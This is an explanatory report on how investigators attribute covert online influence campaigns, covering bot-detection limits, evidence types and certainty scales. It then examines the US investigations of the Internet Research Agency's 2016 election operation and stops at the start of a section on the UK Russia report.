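# How public inquiries into election interference attribute automated influence campaigns

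## What it takes to say who ran a covert online campaign

A covert online campaign is an organised attempt to sway public opinion in which the people behind the messages hide who they are. They may build fake social media accounts, copy the look of a newspaper's website, or pay ordinary users to share a video without mentioning the payment. Since 2016, prosecutors, judges, parliamentarians and intelligence services in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Romania and France have worked to identify who was behind campaigns that involve an election, as have social media companies. An attribution is a reasoned statement of who is responsible for a campaign, with a degree of certainty that the investigators either state or leave the reader to infer.

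*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), a study for two European centres that work on strategic communications and hybrid threats, counts more than 350 removals of manipulative networks announced by the three biggest platforms since 2018. It calls the platforms' attribution practice "dysfunctional" because they typically name a culprit but keep the evidence to themselves. In a public database of 520 such announcements, about two-thirds clearly named an actor. Some of those used softer phrases such as "individuals associated with" a government, whose meaning was not always clear to readers.

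### Bots, paid posters and believers

In an automated account, or bot, software does the posting, liking or following. An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it. The two categories overlap only in part, though people often treat them as the same. A weather service that publishes its forecasts through a program runs a bot and deceives nobody, while an office worker who spends each shift posting as an invented pensioner runs an inauthentic account by hand. VIGINUM, the French state service that detects foreign digital interference, explains in a booklet for the public that operators may automate inauthentic accounts or have real people run them, and that the "trolls" who provoke quarrels online are real people.

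The operator is the person or company that ran the accounts and sites. The sponsor is the state, party or client that ordered or paid for the campaign. One operator can serve several sponsors, and a sponsor can spread work across contractors who don't know about each other.

Suppose three accounts each post the same slogan forty times a day. Software runs the first, a paid worker with a script and a quota runs the second, and the third belongs to a retired teacher who adores the candidate and copies lines from a supporters' chat group. An outside researcher sees the same things in all three cases: high volume, repeated wording, bursts of activity at certain hours, and perhaps a bare profile. The public pages don't show whether a program is posting, whether anyone is being paid, or whether the person believes the slogan. Bot makers also try to make their accounts look human, and *Social Media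 Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review, treats the evolution of concealment techniques as one of the field's main problems.

Real supporters can also become part of an operation without knowing it. Pamment and Smith give the example of a Facebook group that an adversary created to bring about a street demonstration. Hundreds of real people who cared about the cause had signed up by the time Facebook removed the group in 2018.

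Platforms avoid the question of what the people posting believe. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, defines "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" as a sophisticated form of deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The policy applies regardless of content, and it lets Meta remove the operators from a group without removing uninvolved members.

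### Why a count of bots settles so little

Public arguments about online campaigns often start from a count of bots. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of bots and 95% of people, and an investigator runs it on a million accounts, 1% of which are bots. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 bots, but it will also wrongly flag 49,500 of the 990,000 people. Only 16% of the 59,000 flagged accounts will be bots.

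The rarer bots are, the larger the share of accounts a detector flags by mistake. Suppose a detector classifies 95% of bots and 95% of other accounts correctly. In a population of one million accounts, 10% of them bots, it would flag 140,000 accounts, and about 68% of those would be bots. If only 1% of the accounts were bots, the detector would have to be right 99% of the time for half of the flagged accounts to be bots. An outside investigator seldom knows the true share of bots, and so has no good way to tell how many of the flagged accounts are bots.

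Another difficulty is that many real bot detectors return a score and leave the researcher to decide how high it must be to count an account as a bot. Botometer, a tool built for Twitter, rates accounts from 1 (likely human) to 5 (likely bot) using more than a thousand features, such as posting intervals and number of followers. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) applied it to accounts that had supported cancer misinformation. Earlier studies had used cut-offs between 2.5 and 4. A low cut-off misclassifies more people as bots, and a high one misses more bots. The researchers averaged their results over every cut-off in that range, in steps of 0.1, and estimated that 48.5% of users were bots and produced 59.1% of the activity. This is an open way to handle the disagreement, but the figures still depend on the range chosen, and quoting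 "nearly half" without the method would hide that the figure rests on a convention.

Even a perfect detector that found 10,000 bots would not show whether they belonged to one network or to thousands of unconnected hobbyists, which country their operators were in, or who had paid for them. It would also miss a campaign that people ran by hand, such as one in which a firm's two hundred employees posted under invented names.

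### The five steps

An attribution has to answer several questions, and an inquiry can reach a firm answer on one while knowing almost nothing about the next. These are the steps of attribution:

1. Is there one coordinated network, or are these separate people who happen to agree?
2. Is a foreign actor involved?
3. Who operated the network?
4. Who sponsored it?
5. Did it have an effect?

Whether a campaign affected voters is a separate question from the other four, which concern who was responsible. Proof that a foreign ministry paid for ten thousand posts does not show that the posts changed anyone's vote. The Facebook demonstration shows why effect is hard to establish. Pamment and Smith point out that nobody could sensibly say the adversary caused the issue or the demonstration, because the grievance already existed and the participants were sincere.

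Investigators also need to establish separately whether foreign actors were involved. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a Brussels-based organisation that researches disinformation, makes this a precondition in its template for recording incidents of foreign interference. Only then does the template ask whether the foreign actors belong to a state and whether they initiated the campaign or played another part in it. Definitions of "foreign" differ. Meta counts an operation as foreign interference when the operators are in a different country from the audience. Under that definition, a domestic marketing agency paid by a foreign client falls outside the category, while a lone prankster abroad who runs a sufficiently elaborate network could fall inside it. Older versions of Meta's policy prohibited operations "on behalf of" a foreign or government actor, and later had a separate category for government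 interference. The current version has neither, which leaves the question of where the operators are, and login data can answer that.

Even when an inquiry identifies who ran a campaign, its finding can be more or less specific. A headline blaming Russia could be based on any of the four levels of attribution that *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes: people in a certain country; people associated with an organisation, such as an army, who may or may not have acted on orders; an organisation acting for a government; and named individuals working for a named organisation on behalf of a named state.

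A ten-grade scale that Jason Healey, a specialist in cyber conflict, designed for hacking has been adapted to describe a state's role in an influence campaign. At the lower end, the state prohibits attacks from its territory or ignores them. In the middle, a campaign is "state-encouraged" if officials endorse or repeat its claims, "state-shaped" if officials and operators coordinate informally, and "state-coordinated" if the state helps with, for example, contracts or technical support. Higher grades cover states that give the orders or use their own staff, and one covers officials who run an operation that their government never approved. Public material can support a finding of encouragement, but proof of coordination or anything above it is usually in private records.

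### What the evidence can and cannot show

Most current frameworks follow Pamment and Smith (2022) in sorting evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual types, and then by whether it came from open, proprietary or classified sources. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) uses the same scheme without the classified category. Contextual evidence is mostly about content, including what the messages claim, what language they are in, when they appear and who benefits from them.

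Technical evidence consists of the traces a campaign's infrastructure leaves, such as domain registrations, hosting, security certificates and file metadata, and its strength varies enormously. Smith and colleagues examine fondfbr.ru, the site that launched an invented story about Ukrainian authorities deporting children to Spain. The site used a Russian registrar, listed its owner as a "Private Person", shared an internet address with about 1,700 other sites, and renewed a free certificate roughly every ninety days. The researchers concede that plenty of harmless sites look like this. These findings would be very weak evidence without the publicly known fact that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late businessman who founded the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St Petersburg, also created the foundation whose name the site bears.

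After the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, searched for sites that carried the same material under new addresses. They accepted a site only if it matched on at least two technical indicators. Some of the new sites used RT's own name servers, the machines that direct visitors to a web address. Several sent their visitor numbers to the same Google Analytics account as known RT sites. An unrelated operator is unlikely to do either by accident, although a cloned page can carry the original site's tracking code, which is a good reason to require a second match. Evidence this strong can settle whether there is one network and often who operates it. It is much less useful for establishing location, because proxies and virtual private networks disguise where a user is.

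Behavioural evidence helps mainly with the first step. Analysts look for accounts that post identical text within minutes of each other, forward one another's messages in a fixed pattern, or share an improbable number of followers. Smith and colleagues describe Telegram channels that presented themselves as local to Ukrainian regions and reposted the same material from Russian-linked channels. They also warn that behaviour alone rarely confirms an attribution. Political parties, fan clubs and trade unions also ask their members to post the same thing at the same time.

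Anyone can see a campaign's content, and analysts rely on it heavily. Of the 59 research reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 83% analysed the geopolitical context and 83% the narratives, while 20% searched for links between web domains and 15% looked up who owned them. Pamment and Smith also consider content the hardest part to study, because judgements about it are subjective and tied to a particular culture and time. Content can suggest a motive, but it is poor evidence of which of several suspects with that motive ran the campaign. Microsoft notes that countries often share priorities and that some run "false flag" campaigns designed to look like another country's work. Language mistakes used to help show that a campaign was foreign, though AI-generated text makes them rarer.

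Only a few bodies see privileged evidence. Platforms hold logs of account creation, email addresses and the IP addresses from which users connected. Intelligence agencies hold intercepted communications, and banks and payment companies hold records of transfers. Leaks occasionally make internal documents public. Smith and colleagues rate financial records as often the strongest indicators and the hardest to obtain. Identifying the sponsor usually requires privileged evidence, because the sponsor may have contributed only an instruction and a payment.

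Of the 59 reports, 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, 10 added evidence to someone else's, and 4 made none. So 36 started from a finding made by someone else, very often a platform whose logs they could not inspect. The three research groups that wrote half of the reports had data-sharing relationships with platforms and advance notice of removals. Four such reports that name the same culprit may therefore rest on a single body of evidence.

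### Recognising a campaign before naming its author

Investigators can notice that a new operation works like an old one before they can name anyone responsible. VIGINUM developed the concept of an information manipulation set for this purpose. A 2025 report by the SGDSN, the French secretariat for defence and national security to which VIGINUM belongs, defines it as the behaviours, tools, tactics, techniques, procedures and resources that a malicious actor or group of actors uses in one or more digital information operations. VIGINUM defines an operation as a single use of those resources for a tactical aim, and a campaign as a series of operations with a strategic aim.

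Investigators can recognize a set by its characteristic methods before they can name its operator, much as an art historian may assign a painting to an anonymous master. EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) places the set between the single incident and the attribution to an actor. (FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference.) The working group behind the paper, which included VIGINUM and the EU's diplomatic service, identified five sets in Russian operations aimed at Europe. It found that one Russian company, the Social Design Agency, ran three of them, with different tactics and channels. Two sets that look unrelated may therefore have the same operator.

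The working group describes a set as "likely linked to the same threat actor", whereas the French definition allows for a group of actors. The working group's wording points to a weakness in the idea, because analysts who assume common authorship when they build a set cannot later use membership of the set as proof of common authorship. An imitator who has read the published reports could also copy much of the behaviour that defines any set.

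### Words for certainty

*Attributing Endless Mayfly*, a case study for journalists, says that attribution remains an estimate of probability unless there is a confession or some definitive proof. Intelligence services have tried to define the words they use in such estimates. The United States does this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Britain uses a "probability yardstick", which the UK government explains to the public in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

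| US directive | Probability | UK yardstick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
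| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The US and UK scales for describing probability are similar but not interchangeable. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, and a newspaper reader would understand those phrases quite differently.

Both governments use a separate measure, the confidence level, for how well the evidence supports the estimate. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst might also think it very likely that a certain company ran a network but have low confidence in that view, because it rests on one source of doubtful reliability. The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not mix them up.

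Confidence has been harder to define than probability. The directive does not define high, moderate and low confidence, and the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, found that analysts and agencies used the terms inconsistently as a result. Microsoft takes its definitions from a 2007 US intelligence estimate. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question permits a solid judgement, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or corroborated enough for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that there are serious doubts about the sources. Under the British system, analysts rate the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject,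 and state where uncertainty remains.

Smith and colleagues offer analysts a table for converting between such scales, which places "high confidence" beside "likely" at 60 to 79 points out of 100. This seems to be a consequential mistake, because it turns a statement about the evidence into a statement about the odds, the confusion the American rule is meant to prevent. Their advice to report a range is better, since a state's link to its own official account may deserve high confidence while its link to the anonymous accounts that amplify it deserves only moderate or low confidence.

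Courts and intelligence agencies use different terms for certainty. In common-law countries, a civil claim succeeds on the balance of probabilities (Americans say "preponderance of the evidence"), which means more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a standard that judges generally refuse to express as a number. A US indictment requires much less, only probable cause to believe that the accused committed the crime, so its charges are accusations that no trial court has yet tested. An intelligence judgement of "likely" would on its face meet the civil standard, but a judge will want to see the evidence behind it, and the agency may refuse to show it.

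### What each body can see and compel

Attributions differ in large part because investigators have different access to evidence. A commission of inquiry, usually led by a judge, can typically summon witnesses and demand documents, and may read classified files in closed session. It does not convict anyone, and what it publishes depends partly on what the government will release. Parliamentary committees can also call witnesses, but they struggle to compel companies or officials abroad to cooperate, and they generally depend on intelligence agencies to provide secret material.

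Prosecutors are best equipped for the third and fourth steps. With a court's authority, they can obtain account records, private messages and bank transfers, and search premises. Their powers are weaker abroad, where they need the cooperation of another state, which may be the suspect. Judges mostly work with what the parties or the authorities give them.

Intelligence agencies can collect evidence that nobody else can, but they usually publish their conclusions without the proof to protect their sources. VIGINUM is unusual because it works only from public sources, and its legal criteria require that a foreign actor be involved but not that the actor be named. Platforms can see everything on their own services but almost nothing on their competitors'. They can delete a network quickly but cannot question anyone, and Pamment and Smith add that market access and the fear of retaliatory regulation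 can influence whether they name a government. Private researchers and journalists rely on public data and occasional leaks, and have no legal powers to investigate. They also have less data to work with since platforms restricted access in 2024 and 2025.

A body that knows who ran a campaign may still not say so. An agency may want to protect an informant, a researcher may fear a libel suit, and a foreign ministry may be in the middle of a negotiation. Pamment and Smith found that governments usually announce an overall judgement without the details. They name Russian interference in the 2016 American presidential election as a rare exception, in which investigators made the evidence public.

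## The United States, 2016: three investigations of the Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg whose employees posted on American social media under invented American names. It registered in Russia in July 2013 and began targeting the United States the following year. Three public inquiries later examined its activities during the 2016 presidential election. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) published a joint assessment in January 2017. Robert Mueller, whom the Justice Department appointed as special counsel in May 2017 to investigate Russian interference, charged the company in February 2018 and finished his report in March 2019. The Republican-led Senate Intelligence Committee published its findings in five volumes in 2019 and 2020.

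All three investigations attributed the accounts to the Internet Research Agency. They differed in their conclusions about the Russian state's role in the company's work, and in how much of their evidence outsiders could check.

In a separate Russian operation at the same time, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, stole emails from the Clinton campaign and the Democratic Party and released them through fictitious personas and WikiLeaks. Public arguments about "Russian interference" often treat the two operations as one, but proof that the GRU hacked the Democrats does not show who paid for a Facebook page.

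### The intelligence assessment of January 2017

ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017) is a declassified version of the assessment. The CIA, FBI and NSA judged with high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign aimed at the election, to undermine public faith in American democracy, denigrate Clinton, and damage her candidacy and possible presidency. They had equally high confidence that Putin and his government had developed a clear preference for Trump. They also judged that Putin and his government "aspired" to help Trump's chances, when possible, by discrediting Clinton. The CIA and FBI held that view with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

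The agencies left out the supporting intelligence, as they usually do. The public version contained five pages of conclusions and an annex on the state broadcaster RT that a government office had first published in December 2012.

The agencies gave the IRA two bullet points. In one, they described its "likely financier", without giving a name, as a close ally of Putin with ties to Russian intelligence. In the other, they gave second-hand behavioural evidence from a journalist, who said that some accounts had begun to promote Trump as early as December 2015. These accounts seemed to belong to the company because they had earlier supported Russian actions in Ukraine.

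Neither bullet point carries a confidence level, so it is unclear how far the agencies' high confidence that Putin ordered the influence campaign extends to the IRA. The agencies did count a "network of quasi-government trolls" as part of the state's propaganda machine, and they judged that the highest levels of the Russian government approve influence campaigns, particularly politically sensitive ones. Together, these statements imply that the company had state backing. But they are general claims about how Russia works, and the public text includes no instruction, payment or meeting that connects the Kremlin to the IRA's American accounts. The agencies did not assess the campaign's effect, because they do not study American politics or public opinion.

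### Payments, staff records and messages

Mueller's office could compel evidence and intended to use it in court. According to the Justice Department, the office issued more than 2,800 subpoenas, carried out nearly 500 search warrants, obtained more than 230 orders for communications records and interviewed about 500 witnesses. The department described the cooperation of Facebook, Twitter, PayPal and Oath, which then owned Yahoo's email service, as exceptional.

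In February 2018 a grand jury indicted thirteen Russians and three companies, including the IRA. Most of what the public knows about the IRA's internal workings comes from that indictment, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*. Twelve of the thirteen people had worked for the IRA. The thirteenth, Yevgeny Prigozhin, controlled the other two companies, Concord Management and Consulting and Concord Catering.

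Prosecutors alleged that the IRA's technicians rented servers in the United States and set up virtual private networks on them, so that employees in St Petersburg appeared to be connecting from America. Employees also opened hundreds of email accounts with American providers under false names to register or link social media accounts. An investigator with a warrant can use the records of one such email account to trace every persona that depends on it.

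The company's internal documents linked particular accounts to particular managers. The company called the people who ran accounts "specialists", divided them into day and night shifts to suit American time zones, and gave them lists of American holidays. On 10 February 2016 it circulated themes for future posts, with an instruction to criticise Clinton and the other candidates at every opportunity, except Trump and Bernie Sanders, Clinton's main Democratic rival. On 14 September 2016 a reviewer complained that the specialist running the Facebook group "Secured Borders" was publishing too few attacks on Clinton. Facebook users would have seen only an American anti-immigration group with more than 130,000 followers, but the complaint shows that its administrator was supervised by someone at the IRA.

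The closest thing to a confession is an email that Irina Kaverzina, one of the specialists, sent to a relative on 13 September 2017, a week after Facebook disclosed Russian spending on political advertisements. She wrote that the FBI had "busted our activity" and that she and her colleagues had been busy covering their tracks. She added that she had created the pictures and posts, and that Americans had believed their own people wrote them.

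Prosecutors traced the IRA's funding to Prigozhin. They alleged that the IRA submitted budgets to Concord, which recorded its payments as software support and sent them through about fourteen bank accounts in the names of affiliated firms. Mikhail Bystrov, the IRA's general director, met regularly with Prigozhin in 2015 and 2016. In May 2016, three days before Prigozhin turned 55, the IRA used a false account to persuade an American to stand outside the White House with a sign wishing a "Dear Boss" a happy 55th birthday. The IRA told the person only that the sign was for "our boss" and "our funder".

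The much-quoted monthly budget in the indictment, more than 73 million roubles (over $1.25 million) by September 2016, covered all of what Concord called Project Lakhta, which also targeted Russians and people in several other countries. The Justice Department repeated in a later 2018 filing that only some of the project's activities concerned the United States. The IRA employed hundreds of people, and just over eighty of them worked on the American team by July 2016.

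Some Americans carried out the IRA's plans without knowing whom they were helping. Using false personas, the IRA organised rallies in New York, Florida and elsewhere, and paid one person to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Clinton in a prison uniform. After the election it promoted two New York rallies for 12 November 2016, one supporting Trump and one opposing him. The special counsel's office found no evidence that any American had knowingly coordinated with the company.

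Mueller (2019), in *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election*, wrote that the investigation "established" something only where substantial, credible evidence allowed the office to reach a conclusion with confidence. Where it "did not establish" a fact, there might still be some evidence for it. For criminal charges, the office applied the Justice Department's usual test, under which the admissible evidence must probably be enough to obtain and sustain a conviction. That is stricter than the probable cause a grand jury needs, though it is still a prosecutor's prediction about a trial. The office also acknowledged gaps in its evidence, because many witnesses and documents were abroad and some people had deleted their messages.

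### What Facebook and Twitter counted

Investigators relied on the platforms for data on the size of the operation. Most of the figures below are the companies' own, as they appear in Mueller's report. The last row comes from Twitter's public update of January 2018.

| Platform | Accounts | Output | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 470 IRA accounts | About 80,000 posts, January 2015 to August 2017 | 29 million people received posts directly; perhaps 126 million including shares |
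| Facebook advertising | – | More than 3,500 advertisements, about $100,000 | – |
| Instagram | 170 IRA accounts | About 120,000 items | No estimate |
| Twitter | 3,814 IRA accounts | 175,993 tweets in the ten weeks before the election | 1.4 million people notified of possible contact |
| Twitter, separate count | 50,258 automated accounts with some link to Russia | – | – |

The best-known figure in the affair comes from Colin Stretch, then Facebook's general counsel. He told senators in November 2017 that about 126 million people "may have been served" content from an IRA page at some point in a two-year period that ended nine months after the election. That means an item may have appeared in their feeds, whether or not they looked at it. Many of the posts were not about candidates.

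Twitter classed only about 8.4% of the 175,993 tweets as related to the election, or roughly 14,800 tweets, about four per account over ten weeks. This average does not reflect the reach of a few accounts with large followings, such as @TEN_GOP, which posed as the Tennessee Republican Party and attracted more than 100,000 followers. The election-related count also leaves out posts on race, immigration and religion that mentioned no candidate, which were a large part of the IRA's work. Neither the total nor the election-related count measures changed votes.

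The IRA's specialists ran invented people by hand, and the company separately operated a network of bots that amplified existing tweets. The public version of Mueller's report does not give the size of that network, and Twitter's total of 50,258 automated accounts does not measure it. Twitter counted automated accounts that had tweeted about the election and showed at least one sign of a connection to Russia, such as a single login from a Russian internet address or Cyrillic letters in the display name. This method would catch a Russian hobbyist's news bot as readily as an IRA bot. Adding this total to Twitter's count of IRA accounts would therefore mix accounts attributed to the company with accounts that may have no link to it.

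### From the company to the Russian state

The indictment does not attribute the operation to anyone above Prigozhin. Its only mention of business ties to the Russian state is that the Concord companies had "various Russian government contracts". Prosecutors did not need to prove state involvement because they charged a conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the agencies that regulate foreign political activity. They alleged that the defendants had hidden political spending from the Federal Election Commission, failed to register as foreign agents, and lied to obtain visas. American law bans foreign nationals from spending money to influence federal elections whether or not a government supports them.

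Mueller's report suggests more about the state's role, but its published evidence is thin. The version released by the Justice Department describes Prigozhin's ties to Putin as "widely reported", cites press coverage, and mentions photographs of the two together. Redactions cover much of the rest. The report's wording still links the company to the government. It lists the IRA's campaign as one of two operations through which "Russia interfered", and calls the GRU's hacking the Russian government's "second form of interference", which makes the IRA's campaign the first. It also classes the IRA's work as "active measures", a term it defines as typically referring to operations by Russian security services.

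Later releases filled some of the gaps. In November 2020 the department lifted redactions on 22 pages that it had withheld because of proceedings involving the IRA, BuzzFeed News reported. According to CNN (2020), the new passages described how clearly the company's staff had supported Trump. They added more evidence about what the company wanted than about who had directed it.

It is easy to attribute the IRA's goals to the Russian government. EPIC (2020), a privacy group that had sued for the full report, described a newly released IRA document as setting out "the Russian government's goal" of spreading distrust towards the candidates and the political system. In the 2018 indictment, prosecutors had used the same words about spreading distrust to describe the company's goal.

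The Senate Intelligence Committee went furthest, concluding that the IRA had tried to harm Clinton and support Trump at the Kremlin's direction. The finding appears in the second volume of *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, which covers social media and was published in October 2019. The committee's published reasoning starts from Prigozhin's funding and management of the IRA and his closeness to Putin and other senior officials, which it took as signs of Kremlin authorisation. The committee also had access to classified material, and the public version is redacted. It used neither a criminal standard of proof nor the intelligence agencies' confidence levels, so its finding sounds more definite than the 2017 assessment, but there is no common scale for comparing the two.

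After years of denials, Prigozhin said in November 2022 that he had interfered in American elections, and in February 2023 that he had conceived, founded and long managed the IRA. He died that August. His statements confirm the prosecutors' account of who owned and financed the company, although he had something to gain by boasting. They do not show that Putin or anyone else in government gave him orders. The public evidence supports the conclusion that a businessman with state contracts and friends in the Kremlin ran the operation to Russia's advantage. Readers have to rely on bodies that saw more than they published for any conclusion that the government gave an order or had a formal arrangement with him.

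### The charges and the sanctions

The Obama administration imposed sanctions on Russia for the interference on 29 December 2016, before the American government had charged anyone. It had sanctioned Prigozhin nine days earlier, but over Russia's occupation of Crimea and the conflict in Ukraine. In March 2018, a month after the indictment, the Treasury imposed sanctions on the IRA, Prigozhin and others over the 2016 election. In July 2018, Mueller's office also charged twelve GRU officers with the hacking.

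A court seemed unlikely ever to examine the case against the IRA, because sanctions require no trial and Russia does not extradite its citizens. But Concord Management hired American lawyers and pleaded not guilty, which a company can do without sending anyone who might go to prison. It was the only defendant to appear, according to Courthouse News.

Concord first tried to have the conspiracy charge thrown out, but Judge Dabney Friedrich refused in November 2018 (Fogel 2018, *Document*). The two sides then disputed access to evidence. A defendant has a right to see material that prosecutors hold, and in this case the material could reveal how investigators had traced the accounts. In October 2018, an anonymous Twitter account sent reporters what appeared to be files from the case, according to Talking Points Memo's *Judge Sides With Gov’t In Dispute With Russian Company Over Mueller Discovery*.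 Friedrich cited this episode when she sided with the government on restricting access.

The Russian state's role became an issue in April 2019, a week after Mueller's report came out. Concord complained that the report and statements by Attorney General William Barr improperly linked the defendants to the Russian government and expressed an opinion on their guilt, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2019). On 1 July, Friedrich agreed that the government had broken a local rule on what lawyers may say publicly about a pending criminal case. She did so because the report contained information about the case that was not in the indictment, according to *Government Violated D.C. Local Rule in Concord Management Case, Court Finds* (Kannan, 2019). She limited future statements but imposed no sanctions.

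Friedrich's order was meant to protect a future jury from hearing claims that prosecutors had not charged. She did not rule on whether those claims were true, and one website was wrong to repost the order under a label saying that it told Mueller to "stop lying" about Russian interference. Her decision does show that the report and the indictment differed, because Mueller's office was willing to suggest a link to the Russian state in the report but had not set out to prove one in court.

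In March 2020, a few weeks before the trial, prosecutors moved to drop the charges against Concord. They argued that the company wanted the benefits of the American criminal process without its obligations, and had used the case to gather information about how the government investigates. emptywheel's *Yevgeniy Prigozhin Wins His Asymmetric Legal War against DOJ*, a post on a national security blog, accepts that explanation and treats the outcome as a victory for Prigozhin. Concord's lawyers had argued throughout that prosecutors had invented a crime to fit the facts, and because the charges were dismissed, no jury ruled on that argument. Charges against the individuals remained, but no trial court has tested the evidence that the IRA ran the accounts. The prosecution was meant to publicise the attribution, but it also put the investigative methods behind it at risk.

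### The assessment under review

The bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee had already examined the intelligence agencies' work. It published initial findings in *Committee Findings on the 2017 Intelligence Community Assessment* (2018) and a full review in April 2020, as the fourth volume of its report. The committee found the assessment coherent and well constructed, saw no sign of political pressure on the analysts, and considered the NSA's lower confidence in the "aspired" judgment a reasonable disagreement.

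In May 2025, after Trump returned to office, the new CIA director, John Ratcliffe, ordered a review of how analysts had prepared the most highly classified version of the assessment. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) sharply criticises one judgement and supports much of the rest.

| Judgement of January 2017 | Confidence then | CIA review of 2025 |
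|---|---|---|
| Putin's campaign aimed to undermine faith in the election and denigrate Clinton | High | Several high-quality sources; not in dispute |
| Putin had a clear preference for Trump | High | Not examined separately |
| Putin "aspired" to help Trump win | CIA and FBI high, NSA moderate | High confidence unjustified; moderate fits better |
| The GRU passed stolen emails to WikiLeaks | High | No criticism |
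| The IRA's accounts and its financier | None stated | Not mentioned |
| Effect on the result | No assessment made | Not mentioned |

The reviewers objected to "high confidence" because the judgement relied on a single classified CIA report, whereas the agencies' own definition of the term calls for multiple sources. One clause in that report was so ambiguous that, according to a senior officer, "five people read it five ways". The assessment also left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. Two senior CIA managers responsible for Russia had asked John Brennan, then the agency's director, to remove the judgement. The omitted reporting seems relevant to the "clear preference" too, though the reviewers did not pursue that.

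They also objected to the haste. The main authors had less than a week to write the assessment, and colleagues at other agencies had less than two days to comment. Another objection was to the inclusion of the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. FBI leaders had insisted on including it. A summary went into an annex with a note that analysts had not used it to reach their conclusions, but the main text cited the annex as support for the "aspired" judgement. The senators had concluded in 2020 that the dossier played no part in the analysis. That may be true, but the CIA's criticism is fair because the main text presented the dossier to readers as supporting evidence.

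The reviewers checked the ambiguous clause against the raw intelligence and found that the assessment's interpretation was the most consistent with it. They counted 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources that the assessment drew on, and judged it defensible overall. The officers who drafted it said they had felt no pressure to reach a particular conclusion.

Ratcliffe presented the review differently. He wrote on X that officials under Obama had "manipulated intelligence", as Babel's *In a new report, the CIA supports the conclusion* (2025) noted in comparing his statement with the findings. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, accused him of encouraging people to rewrite history. Brian Taylor, a political scientist at Syracuse University, said in the Maxwell School's *Taylor Talks to AP About CIA Report Criticizing Investigation of Russia's Support* (2025) that the review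 neither changes nor addresses the underlying evidence. That is correct for the IRA but too sweeping for the "aspired" judgment, where the reviewers did go back to the raw intelligence.

Later that July, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released documents from 2016 and accused Obama and other officials of a treasonous conspiracy to manufacture the assessment. She argued mainly that intelligence officials had earlier concluded that Russia did not alter the result by hacking election systems, and that the White House then ordered a different conclusion. She also released a report by Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee, who argued that the "aspired" judgement rested on a fragment of one sentence.

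House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard's Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) rejects Gabbard's accusation as "baseless" and an attempt to distract from a dispute over the Jeffrey Epstein files. The 2017 assessment released by ODNI is enough to answer her on the hacking of election systems. It includes the Department of Homeland Security's view that the systems the Russians had reached were not involved in counting votes. An agency can conclude both that Russia did not change the count and that it tried to influence voters. The House staff's objection to the word "aspired" is stronger, and the CIA reviewers partly share it.

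There is therefore room for reasonable dispute about what Putin hoped for, or at least about how confident anyone should be. There is no reasonable dispute about who ran the IRA's accounts, and neither side's documents from 2025 identify another operator. The company's internal instructions show that it favoured Trump by early 2016, a finding that does not depend on the disputed CIA report. The instructions cannot show that Putin favoured him, since Prigozhin could have guessed at Putin's wishes or had his own reasons.

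The dispute has since moved into the criminal courts. *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases* (Deese, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Brennan's lawyers expected prosecutors to charge him in two investigations, and that he was due before a grand jury in Florida on 15 October. A trial about how officials prepared the assessment, or what they later said about it, could make public more of the classified reporting on Putin's intentions. It would be unlikely to test the payments, staff records and emails that connect the accounts to St Petersburg.

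## The United Kingdom: an inquiry with no official assessment to examine

A British parliamentary committee found that nobody in government had written an assessment of Russia's role in the referendum of 23 June 2016, in which the country voted by 51.9% to 48.1% to leave the European Union. The committee had similar access to secrets to the American senators who examined Russia's role in the 2016 election, but the senators had an intelligence assessment to check.

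The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), made up of nine MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies, looked at the referendum as part of a wider inquiry into the Russian threat. Its findings, usually called the Russia report, were ready in October 2019, but according to Fortune (2020) the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blocked their release until well after that winter's general election. The committee published the report on 21 July 2020. It could neither confirm nor exclude Russian interference in the referendum.

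### Six lines of text

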